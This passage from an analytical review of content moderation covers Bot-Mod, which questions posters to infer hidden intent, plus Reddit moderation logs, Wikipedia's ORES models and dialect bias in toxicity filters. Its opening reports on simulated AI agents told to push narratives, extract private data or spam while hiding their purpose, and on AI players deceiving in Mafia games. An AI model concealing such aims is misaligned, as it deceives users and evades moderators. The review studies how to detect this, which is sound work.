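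Questions helped most with comments, which were less than half as long as posts and so gave the moderator less information. But in familiar communities, they also led to more false alarms. Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 78 of 534 benign comments (14.6%), compared with 41 (7.7%) when the model answered directly from the text. In new communities the rate fell slightly, from 12.6% to 10.7%, so the increase may depend on the community.

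Bot-Mod missed a third of malicious agents in familiar communities and 42% in new ones. It most often mistook narrative pushing and elicitation for organic contribution, because agents with those aims stay on topic. In new communities, eliciting agents' answers pointed slightly towards the wrong intent. Bot-Mod labelled only 30% of spam agents as spam in familiar communities and 21% in new ones, but no other method in the main comparison exceeded 7%.

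Bot-Mod's performance depended on the questions asked. When it scored answers to AgentXposed's questions, it did little better than with the post alone. Most of the gain came from its own questions about process and hidden goals, and dropping the request for checkable details made almost no difference. Such details could still help a moderator, because Bot-Mod scores only the wording of an answer and never looks up the links. Bot-Mod also still performed well in a simple test in which agents tried to hide their purpose once questioning began.

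The choice of moderator model mattered even more for benign posters. When Mistral-7B replaced Qwen3-8B, the composite score in familiar communities rose slightly to 0.738, but Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 35% of benign posts and comments, nearly four times as many as with Qwen3-8B. An operator who chose between the two models by composite score would have picked Mistral-7B.

Even the version with Qwen3-8B would raise many false alarms on a real forum. In familiar communities, 85% of its flags were correct, but about 44% of the test items came from malicious agents. If only 5% of posters were malicious, as in the housing example, about 28% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

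Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, assigned intent in a similar way. Their AI agents posed as recruiters, journalists or funding officers and chatted with simulated victims. The researchers told the agents to extract private information in 900 conversations and left out that goal in another 450. Al-Lawati and colleagues recreated these agents and used Bot-Mod to question them, without retuning it. Bot-Mod got an F1 score of 0.867, compared with 0.771 for judging intent directly from the text. With two attackers for every honest agent, as in the original dataset, flagging everyone would score 0.80, so 0.771 is poor.

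### Certain labels, artificial posters

The researchers know what they told each agent to do, but not whether the agent did it. They used GPT-5.1 to check that the instructions matched the intended purpose, but they don't report checking the resulting posts. A small model told to promote a wallet may instead write a harmless comment about exchange rates. The reference label would still be "malicious", so some of Bot-Mod's misses may be harmless posts.

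Bot-Mod also depends on how well one language model predicts another's replies. The model may be much worse at predicting people, who write more briefly and have odder reasons for posting. A stronger moderator than Qwen3-8B would probably do better against the same agents, but an operator who wanted to question people would first have to collect human answers and refit β and μ.

AI agents also misbehave differently from people. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written bullying with chats in which teenagers had played assigned roles, such as bully, victim or the victim's supporter. The AI versions kept the broad structure, including the bullies' power over their victims. But GPT-4o toned down the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama 3.3 blurred the differences between roles. A moderator's error rate could therefore depend on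 which model wrote the test. The teenagers were acting too, so even their chats show how teenagers think bullies behave.

Readers can easily miss such distortions. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people real Reddit conversations beside AI-written ones, and these readers mistook the AI-written conversation for the human one 39% of the time. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) point out in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* that believable text does not guarantee believable social behaviour. In their simulated discussions, which included AI trolls, the participants seldom chose to stay silent, though real people often do.

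Real trolls may not have a fixed purpose either. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) studied what leads ordinary people to troll in a simulated online discussion. Being in a bad mood and seeing other people's troll posts together doubled the probability that a participant would troll. In comments on a large news site, mood and context explained trolling better than a person's history of trolling did. An agent with a standing instruction to provoke cannot represent someone who asks a sincere question about housing and turns nasty after repeated rude replies.

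### People who lie or hide a role

Experiments with people avoid some of these problems. For *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (2018), Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues had participants write true or false accounts of their weekend plans. A classifier judged more than 80% of the accounts correctly, but its accuracy fell to 63% on a new group of participants.

Language models have done little better than chance at spotting lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and interviews with students who denied cheating on a quiz. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are in such studies. Bot-Mod was right about roughly 80% of items in familiar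 communities, possibly because small AI agents are worse than people at hiding their intent.

Markowitz and Levine also guided the models with seven theories of deception, such as the idea that liars prefer details nobody can check. Average accuracy under each theory stayed between 51% and 59%, but the share of statements the models accepted as true ranged from 32% to 88%. An operator who adds a theory of trolling to a prompt might likewise change how many people the model flags without making it better at identifying trolls.

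Longer conversations seem to make intent easier to judge. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used the party game Mafia, where some players secretly belong to the mafia and try to pass as townspeople. GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts and named two suspects. In games between people, it got at least one right 58.6% of the time, compared with about 40% for random guessing. Its success rate rose from 46% after one day of play to 74% after three. In games between GPT-4o agents, it averaged 52.3%, compared with 38% for guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players were better deceivers, but they had only 28 human games and 35 AI games, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

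### Questioning real people

A model may treat being questioned as a sign of guilt. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, an earlier study by Markowitz and Levine, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged video or audio of people who were lying or telling the truth. When people denied that they had cheated, it classified more than three-quarters of them as liars. Higley's *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (2025) reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Because it also classified 80.5% of truths as lies, its verdict was almost worthless as evidence. If a moderator asked the woman on the waiting list whether she was trolling and she said no, she would be in the same position as the people who denied cheating.

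Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, but Qwen3-8B showed a milder version of the same problem. Its false positive rate in familiar communities rose from 5.5% to 15.8% when Al-Lawati and colleagues gave it the questions and answers along with the post and asked for a direct verdict. Bot-Mod's way of scoring answers avoided most of that increase.

People can also refuse to answer. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) ran a four-month experiment on r/pics, a Reddit photo forum with more than 29 million members. They randomly chose 442 of the 880 banned users who appealed and sent them a form with questions about their behaviour and the forum's rules. Moderators saw the appeal only if the user completed the form. Just 131 did, although it took them a median of less than five minutes.

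Nobody had assigned these users a purpose, so the best available clues to their sincerity were the wording of their first message and the moderators' decisions. Both suggest that the form deterred insincere users more than sincere ones. Only 8.7% of users whose first message was toxic completed the form, versus 32.7% of the rest. Moderators also granted roughly as many appeals among users who got the form as among those who didn't, so most people with a good case apparently persisted.

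Silence was still weak evidence about any one person. Users with toxic messages were only about 1.4 times as likely to give up as the others. About 259 people gave up after a non-toxic message, five times as many as after a toxic one. Ordinary posters would have even less reason to answer than these users, who wanted a ban lifted.

Users who do answer may lie. Reddit moderators told Atreja and colleagues that they looked for apologies, effort and knowledge of the rules. One had asked a user to write at least 200 words as a sign of good faith. That was a fair test of effort before the experiment ran in 2022, but a chatbot can now write a 200-word apology in seconds. Another moderator worried that once people learned the right answers, "the value of the investigation is diminished".

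Sincere people may also resent the questions, especially one that begins by accusing them of a hidden goal. As designed, Bot-Mod would question nearly everyone whose post had passed an ordinary content filter. A platform could question fewer people by accepting less certainty. When Al-Lawati and colleagues lowered the certainty Bot-Mod needed to stop asking questions from 98% to 85%, it asked an average of 0.9 questions per item in familiar communities instead of 2.85. Its false positive rate fell from 9.1% to 7.0%, and its F1 score for detecting malicious agents fell only from 0.751 to 0.732.

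## What moderation records from Reddit and Wikipedia show

Moderation records come from real posters and moderators, unlike the experiments with AI agents. The moderators usually knew their community and could read the whole thread before deciding. But nobody assigned the posters a purpose or asked them what they meant, so researchers either treat the moderators' decisions as correct or ask other people to judge intent afterwards.

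### Five years of public logs from Reddit

Some Reddit communities publish their moderation logs through an account that copies every action to a public feed. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used these logs to study how often moderators contradict one another. The study covered 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments in 24 communities over five years. People took 56% of the actions and bots took the rest.

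The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most of them, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism, dealt with politics or other controversial subjects. Moderators who work in public may behave differently from those who don't, and forums on less controversial subjects, such as knitting, probably have fewer disputes over trolling.

Disputed cases, which Alipour and colleagues call the gray area, account for 13.5% of the actions, which they describe as one case in seven. But a disputed comment has at least two actions by definition. If the 13.5% counts actions, as their wording suggests, no more than about 8% of comments were disputed.

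Even that share can't be used as a rate of disagreement. Paid annotators all label the same posts, so their disagreements are visible. But the average comment in these logs received only 1.15 actions, so most comments had one moderator. A removal may go undisputed because every moderator would have supported it or because nobody else looked at it.

### How many disputes began with a bot

Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of disputes involved only people and 46% involved at least one bot. They also report that 87% of disputes began with a bot's action and ended with a person's, and conclude that bots produce 87% of the gray area. The 54% and 87% figures can't describe the same set of disputes, because a dispute that involves only people can't begin with a bot's action.

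The 87% probably covers only the disputes in which a bot took part, which would mean that about 40% of all disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. Another possibility is that one figure counts actions and the other counts cases, but then disputes among people would need about 14 times as many actions each as disputes with bots, which is hard to believe.

When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. People who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the disputes where a person acted directly after a bot, the person approved a comment the bot had removed.

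A dispute that starts with a removal includes an approval by definition, so disputes alone don't show how often people reverse bots. Bots took about 1.9 million actions in all, and the disputes that involved them contain only 267,000 actions, including those taken by people. So at most 14% of the bots' actions ended up in a dispute. The rest include correct removals and an unknown number of mistakes that nobody noticed.

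Many of the reversed removals came from crude word filters. AutoModerator, a Reddit tool that applies rules written by a forum's moderators, removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. The writer was evidently a European joking about himself. AutoModerator removed another comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which matched a filter that enforced a ban on transgender topics.

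In the political forums, people rarely restored comments that AutoModerator had removed by mistake, such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot". The same kind of error can therefore be recorded as a disputed case in one forum and as a correct removal in another.

Alipour and colleagues left out everything after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that language models would not affect the results. The bots in these logs are mostly simple programs, which can make mistakes no current language model would, such as taking "entrenched" for a remark about trans people. Their record is therefore poor evidence about language-model moderators.

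### Trolling and the other reasons for disputes

Moderators and bots can attach a reason to an action, but Alipour and colleagues could interpret the reason for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments. They sorted these reasons by type of rule and set aside comments that moderators had acted on only because a whole thread was under review.

Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9%), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) also made up larger shares of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Formatting rules, which a moderator can apply by looking at the comment, accounted for about 11% of undisputed cases and seldom led to disputes.

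The pattern fits the idea that working moderators find intent rules harder to apply consistently than content rules. But the effect is moderate. If 8% of all cases were disputed, these shares imply that about 15% of trolling cases would be disputed.

A removal logged as "trolling" is also weak evidence that anyone judged the poster's motive. A bot may have added the label after matching a word, and the person who restored the comment didn't have to explain why. Some of these disputes may be two moderators disagreeing about a poster's intent, while others are a person reversing a filter's removal.

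Alipour and colleagues also looked at 11,587 cases in which one moderator reversed another's decision. On average, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer. They interpret this as experts correcting beginners. It could equally mean that newer moderators hesitate to overrule more experienced ones, and 51 days is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years.

### Six models on the same comments

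Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models would reach the decisions that moderators had reached. They drew 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed. Within each half, as many cases had ended in removal as in approval. Each model received the community's name, description and rules along with the comment, and had to answer "approve" or "remove". The reference label was the last action in the log. These are the macro-F1 scores:

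| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Every model did worse on human decisions that people had disputed than on undisputed ones. Even on undisputed decisions, the best model, Llama 70B, did not score far above the 0.5 or so that coin flips would get on a balanced sample. Newer models did far better on the HateCheck sentences, which contain the answer.

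The models probably did badly here in part because they had neither the thread nor the poster's history, both of which the moderators could consult. For example, moderators removed a cheerful comment about prices going back up and buying more while at work. Nothing in the comment explains the removal, so the reason was presumably elsewhere.

The results for undisputed bot decisions support this explanation. The models scored about as badly on these as on disputes among people. A bot may remove a comment because the account is new or has a low reputation score, information the models can't see. Alipour and colleagues tried to exclude such cases but acknowledge that their method may have missed some.

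Prompt wording also affected the scores. The researchers tried 11 prompts on the four open Llama and Qwen models, but only one on Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Qwen 7B's score had a standard deviation of 0.07 across prompts, so GPT-5 Mini's 0.42 might have been noticeably different with another wording. All six models are small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might apply a forum's rules better, but it would still lack the threads that the researchers left out.

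### Measuring how hard a comment is

To find out whether disputed comments are harder to judge from their text, Alipour and colleagues used a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI. It compares two predictions of the moderators' final decision, one from a model that reads the comment and one from a baseline that doesn't:

PVI = log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the comment) − log₂(probability of the actual decision, without the comment)

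Suppose half of all comments are removed, so the baseline gives each comment a 50% chance of removal. If the model reads a removed comment and gives it an 80% chance of removal, the PVI is 0.68. If the text misleads the model into giving it a 20% chance, the PVI is −1.32. A PVI of zero means that reading the comment made no difference to the prediction. The model was RoBERTa-large, an older language model. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had a score for every case.

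Comments that people disagreed about had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at almost every point of the distribution, meaning they were harder to judge from their text. Comments on which a person disagreed with a bot had higher PVI and were the easiest of all to judge, which makes sense if most were harmless comments that had triggered a word filter.

One comment from a dispute among people called something "a good experiment" after initial doubts. Its PVI was −2.89, meaning the model assigned only about a 7% probability to its removal.

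Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes among people are intrinsically hard, and that more capable models may not help much. But PVI measures how hard a decision is for one model with one kind of evidence, so it can't establish either point. A moderator who could read the thread might have found the "good experiment" comment easy to judge.

The reference label also limits how well any model can score. When moderators disagree, the last action depends partly on who reviewed the case last. If the more likely outcome of each dispute had a 60% chance, even the best possible model of these moderators would predict only 60% of the outcomes. A low score on disputed cases could therefore come from a weak model, missing context, or a nearly random label.

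The researchers also examined what made Llama 70B more likely to agree with a human moderator in a disputed case. They compared its answer with each moderator's action separately. When two people had taken opposite actions, the model had to agree with one and disagree with the other, so agreement started near half, at about 53%. Their estimates imply these changes from that starting point:

- Clearer text, by two standard deviations of PVI, raised agreement to about 65%.
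- A more experienced moderator, again by two standard deviations, raised it to about 56%.
- Approvals lowered it to about 49%, because the model agreed more readily with removals.
- Differences between communities moved it between about 46% and 60% in typical cases.

The model also agreed with moderators more often on comments about a forum's own subject than on low-effort or "borderline" ones. The analysis found no clear effect in either direction for borderline comments, a category that includes advertisements and throwaway jokes such as "Keanu moment" as well as trolling. Alipour and colleagues nonetheless take the borderline result as confirmation that trolling is a blind spot for language models. There is better evidence that people disagree about trolling than that this model was especially bad at judging it.

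### Wikipedia's assumption of good faith

Under a guideline quoted in Goldman's *Assuming Good Faith Online* (2024), Wikipedia's volunteers are supposed to assume that other editors "are not deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia", even when an edit does harm. They can drop this assumption when there is obvious evidence against it. Doubt about intent therefore counts in the editor's favour, whereas under Meta's slur rule it counts against the poster. Other Wikipedia editors can still undo the edit.

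Goldman argues that large internet services can no longer assume that users act in good faith, because spammers, trolls and state-sponsored attackers target all such services. He adds that Wikipedia's volunteers have become suspicious of newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

The norm of assuming good faith can coexist with suspicion partly because vandalism is a small share of a very large number of edits. According to a Wikimedia help page, *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, about one edit in 20 on English Wikipedia has problems, and only about half of those are intentional vandalism. An editor who assumes good faith will therefore be right about 39 times in 40. But English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019, *ORES*). At that rate, about 3,500 of them would be vandalism, and the volunteers who patrol new edits spend their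 time on these.

### Teaching a model to recognise good faith

The ORES service scores Wikipedia edits with machine-learning models. When its developers first discussed modelling patrol work with Wikipedia's volunteers, they learned that patrollers wanted to respond very differently to vandals and to people who had made an honest mistake. The developers therefore built two models, "damaging" and "goodfaith", so that patrollers could look for edits that were harmful but well meant.

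Wikipedia volunteers labelled the training data, judging separately whether each edit did damage and whether its author seemed to be acting in good faith. The labelling tool hid who had made the edit, to reduce bias against certain kinds of editors. *model_card_toolkit test* (ACraze, 2021), a draft description of the English goodfaith model, lists the model's training data as about 20,000 edits from 2015.

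The labels record perceived intent, and the volunteers had less evidence than a patroller normally would because they saw single edits without knowing who made them. They couldn't distinguish someone who added a wrong date to one article, and may have misread a source, from someone who added wrong dates to 30 articles in an hour, and probably hadn't.

According to the help page, the filter for "very likely good faith" is correct about 99% of the time and finds well over 90% of good-faith edits. The 99% figure is only 1.5 percentage points better than approving every edit, which would be right 97.5% of the time because about 25 of every 1,000 edits are vandalism. At 99% precision, the filter would still label roughly 9 of those 25 "very likely good faith".

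Finding bad faith is much harder. The help page describes one of the two bad-faith filters as having medium accuracy and the other as less accurate. It gives percentages only for the related filters that look for damage. The broadest of these catches 82% of problem edits, but only 15% of the edits it selects have problems. More than 90% of the edits selected by the strictest filter have problems, but it finds only about 10% of all problem edits.

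The two models also did poorly at finding honest mistakes, which was the reason for building both. *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia* (Halfak, 2017) reports that a team searched for edits that were "likely" damaging and "very likely" in good faith. At the strict settings they had chosen, they found none in practice. One possible explanation is that the goodfaith model relied heavily on signs of damage, so it rarely gave a harmful edit a high score for good faith.

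Halfak recommended looser settings, which did return some edits. Of the 30 that were checked, 19 were damaging in some way. The ticket doesn't include how many of the 19 were honest mistakes, which the patrollers needed to know.

Performance also varied between languages. On Japanese Wikipedia, the goodfaith model was not useful enough for filters, according to *Why is jawiki's goodfaith model so bad?* (2019), a ticket on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker.

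### Newcomers and unregistered editors

Anyone can edit Wikipedia without an account, and unregistered editors vandalise more often than registered ones. A model that learns this will rate every unregistered editor's work as more likely to be damaging, including the work of careful editors. ORES lets users measure the effect by changing one fact about an edit and requesting a new score. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, ORES gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if its author was registered and 8.8% if the author was not.

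ORES's early damage models were far more biased against unregistered users than the later ones, and editors complained about this soon after launch. When the developers labeled every edit in a test set as the work of an unregistered or new editor, the model flagged nearly every one. A different type of model, built from many small decision trees, could still separate good edits from bad ones in the same test. The developers switched to it, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

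*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) used the same feature to keep identity out of its results. The paper studied people who edit Wikipedia through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and had the goodfaith model treat every edit as the work of a new account. Any difference in scores between groups then had to come from the edits. An operator could run a similar check on a language-model moderator by changing the account details in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

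A biased model can still make people's decisions fairer. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia where patrollers saw coloured flags beside edits that the ORES model scored as likely to be damaging. Patrollers could also see whether an editor was registered and had a profile page. The researchers compared edits scoring just above the threshold for a flag with edits just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often patrollers undid edits was probably due to the flag.

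ORES flags made Wikipedia patrollers more likely to undo an edit, especially one by an established editor. Patrollers had apparently already been watching newcomers and unregistered editors closely, and the flags drew their attention to bad edits by people they would otherwise have trusted. This happened even though ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues found.

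They also measured a Wikipedia counterpart to disputed cases, calling a decision to undo an edit controversial if a third editor then reversed it. Near the thresholds, between 3% and 4% of decisions to undo an edit were controversial. Flags lowered that share, which suggests that patrollers made fewer decisions that others found unfair when they had a flag to go on. Other editors may also have been less willing to challenge a decision after seeing the flag.

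### From good faith to revert risk

Wikimedia is now replacing both ORES models, "damaging" and "goodfaith", with models called Revert Risk, and moving to newer infrastructure called Lift Wing, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*. A Revert Risk model predicts whether other editors will need to undo an edit. The version described in *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk* uses data such as the number of references, images and links, so it can work in any language.

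The new approach spares volunteers from labeling thousands of edits for each language, but it no longer assesses motive. A vandal and a newcomer who has misunderstood a guideline can get the same high score, so a patroller has to work out which of them needs an explanation.

Operators still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Wikimedia Phabricator lists a target false positive rate of 15% for a new moderator dashboard. If one edit in 20 has problems, that would mean about 140 false alarms in every 1,000 edits, so a person would need to check the results before undoing anything. Halfaker and Geiger describe an earlier bot on Spanish Wikipedia that automatically undid edits with high ORES damage scores, until volunteers examined its mistakes and blocked it.

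Revert Risk may also reproduce the habits of the people whose decisions it predicts. If patrollers undo newcomers' edits too readily, a model can predict those decisions accurately by scoring newcomers' edits just as harshly. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) notes that scores from ORES, an older system, influence whether people undo an edit, so the decisions used to train newer models may partly reflect those scores.

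### What each record treats as the truth

The Reddit test treats the last moderator's action as correct, even though that action may not reflect any view about intent. A moderator might remove the housing question because the forum bans posts about immigration, or because they decide that the woman on the waiting list is a troll. The log shows the same removal either way, though in the second case it may also give a reason. If nobody else looks at her post, the moderator's mistake about her enters the data as an undisputed case.

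Wikipedia's volunteers judged damage and good faith separately, so they could record that an edit was damaging but its author meant well. This makes their labels better evidence about intent than Reddit's moderation records. The same two questions would suit a Reddit moderator who wanted to remove the woman's post without calling her a troll. But the volunteers were still guessing at intent, and neither Wikipedia's records nor Reddit's include the poster's own account.

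## Whether errors fall more heavily on some dialects

Wikipedia's labelling tool hid who had made each edit, but a moderator who knows nothing about a poster can still see how they write. Readers judge a post's tone partly from its dialect (the vocabulary, grammar and conventions usually shared by people from one region or community), and outsiders can misread the tone. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a white American but often signals banter in African American communities.

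Such misreadings matter more under an intent rule. To apply a ban on provocation, a moderator has to decide whether the writer was angry, joking or sneering, which is what outsiders misread. If the woman on the waiting list writes "How come immigrants get housed before us lot?", a moderator who doesn't use the phrase "us lot" may hear contempt in it. A ban on posting phone numbers avoids this problem because digits are the same in every dialect. But content rules about offensive words can go wrong in a similar way, and most of the research is about those.

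### Two ways to audit a moderator

Researchers can look for bias by collecting posts by people from two groups and comparing the moderator's error rates. This shows how the moderator treats real posts. But the groups may discuss different subjects or swear at different rates, so a gap doesn't prove that dialect caused it. The error rates also depend on reference labels, which may be wrong if annotators misread one of the dialects.

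The other way is to rewrite a message in a second dialect and check whether the moderator's answer changes. This design suits intent rules because both versions have the same purpose. If a moderator calls one version sincere and the other trolling, it has made a mistake, and the auditor can tell without knowing the true intent. But a rewrite can shift the meaning slightly or turn into caricature, and the test doesn't measure how many real posts a moderator gets wrong.

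Small differences in error rates add up. Suppose two groups each write 100,000 acceptable posts, and a moderator has a false positive rate of 4% for one group and 8% for the other. It wrongly flags 4,000 posts from the first group and 8,000 from the second. Penalties that accumulate widen the gap. Suppose everyone makes 50 acceptable posts a year, each flag brings a strike, and the platform suspends anyone with four strikes. If errors are independent and nobody appeals, about 14% of the first group would be suspended within a year, compared with 57% of the second.

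Auditors who compare many dialects can also mistake chance differences for real gaps. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a moderator with a 10% error rate in each of ten languages. With 100 test posts per language, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. They estimate that an auditor needs about 200 posts per language to reliably detect a language served 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

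### Early audits of African American English

African American English is a dialect that many African Americans and some other people speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

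The classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English (94% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive. An operator who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served these writers better. Some of the annotators' labels were probably wrong, in which case the actual false positive rate was higher than 46%.

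Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five. The annotators' own views are part of the cause. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

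*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study of prejudice in language models by Hofmann and colleagues (2024). The models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, but made negative judgments when only the dialect hinted at the writer's race. The contrast was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, so training may have taught them to speak politely about race without changing how they reacted to the dialect. This is a concern for moderation, where posters seldom state their race, although judging a speaker negatively is not the same as believing that they posted in bad faith.

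### Community members on reclaimed slurs

What a reclaimed slur means depends heavily on who is speaking, so it makes sense to ask members of the community. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, using 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men, and "bitch". Chance and Chang later tested language models on the same posts.

Twenty-one people completed the task, nine for "bitch" and six for each of the other slurs. All belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged. Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, who are far from typical users, and don't claim that the participants represent their communities.

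The annotators saw only the text. They judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the community, and whether it was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if a community member had written it, and if an outsider had. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low throughout.

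| Question | N-word | Slur for gay men | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The alpha of −0.06 may be misleading. If nearly everyone would report an outsider who used the n-word, alpha could be close to zero even though people mostly agreed. That explanation fits the disagreement about reclamation less well. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation into one category, the people judging each post were unanimous on only 11% to 13% of posts.

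Some annotators disagreed because they lacked context. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Others disagreed because they had different experiences of the words. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur for gay men, and saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. A platform can't resolve this kind of disagreement by recruiting more community members, because they may differ about who is entitled to use a word.

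The only automated system in the study was Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The researchers compared its score for attacks on identity, from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who would report each post. For posts containing the n-word, the two differed by an average of 0.42 if the author was a member of the community, but only 0.14 if the author was an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these posts much as the annotators would have if outsiders had written them all. It gave each of them at least 0.40.

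For "bitch", Perspective's scores differed from what annotators wanted by 0.18 for members and 0.22 for outsiders. For the slur for gay men, the differences were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the post used a British slang word for cigarette that is also the slur.

When Chance and Chang tested language models on these posts, agreement with the community's majority was again worst for the n-word. Almost every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04. They argue that such systems disproportionately burden Black users. That may well be true, but these kappas are weak evidence for it, because the six annotators' own alpha for the n-word was −0.025 when the kinds of reclamation were merged. Another six people might have produced quite different majority labels. Perspective's minimum score of 0.40 is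 better evidence of unequal treatment, because it doesn't depend on those labels.

### Newer filters and English dialects

The largest recent rewriting test, in *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), used prompts for image generators instead of posts. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, in five dialects, and three text filters screened all the versions. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English. The rate rose to 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a dialect associated with Mexican Americans. But it barely changed in Indian English and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English, so unfamiliar dialects did not always raise the error rate.

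To check whether the filters were simply reacting to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a model that measures similarity of meaning rated them as changed as much as the dialect versions. In the worst case, dialect raised the rate of flags by 28 percentage points more than typos did. But some of the increase may come from extra words in the dialect versions. In one, an unmade bed became an "unmade bed all messed up", and the filter's score rose from 0.07 to 0.69.

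OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the opposite direction, catching 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English but 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. On a social network, a gap like this would leave speakers of those dialects less protected from abuse written in them, and an audit that counted only wrongful removals would miss it.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, found much less variation. They had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements, mostly produced by software, in 60 varieties of ten languages. On average, a model's accuracy in a dialect was within about 4 percentage points of its accuracy in the standard variety.

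The models were consistently poor, matching the human ratings only about 49% of the time. A model with similar accuracy across dialects might also still be biased, flagging too much in one dialect and too little in another. Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings measuring what ToxiGen, the source dataset, calls toxic intent, while the models rated how harmful each statement was.

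Slang causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two older classifiers on queer slang, and both rated reclaimed slurs among the most toxic examples. One rated gay men's slang the most toxic overall, and the other bisexual women's slang. Switching from one classifier to the other might therefore change which group a platform wrongly flags most.

### Languages beyond English

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety software, tested five open systems in eleven languages using HateCheck and its multilingual versions. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counterspeech that quotes it, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Here are results for the two largest systems, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, in four of the languages.

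| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
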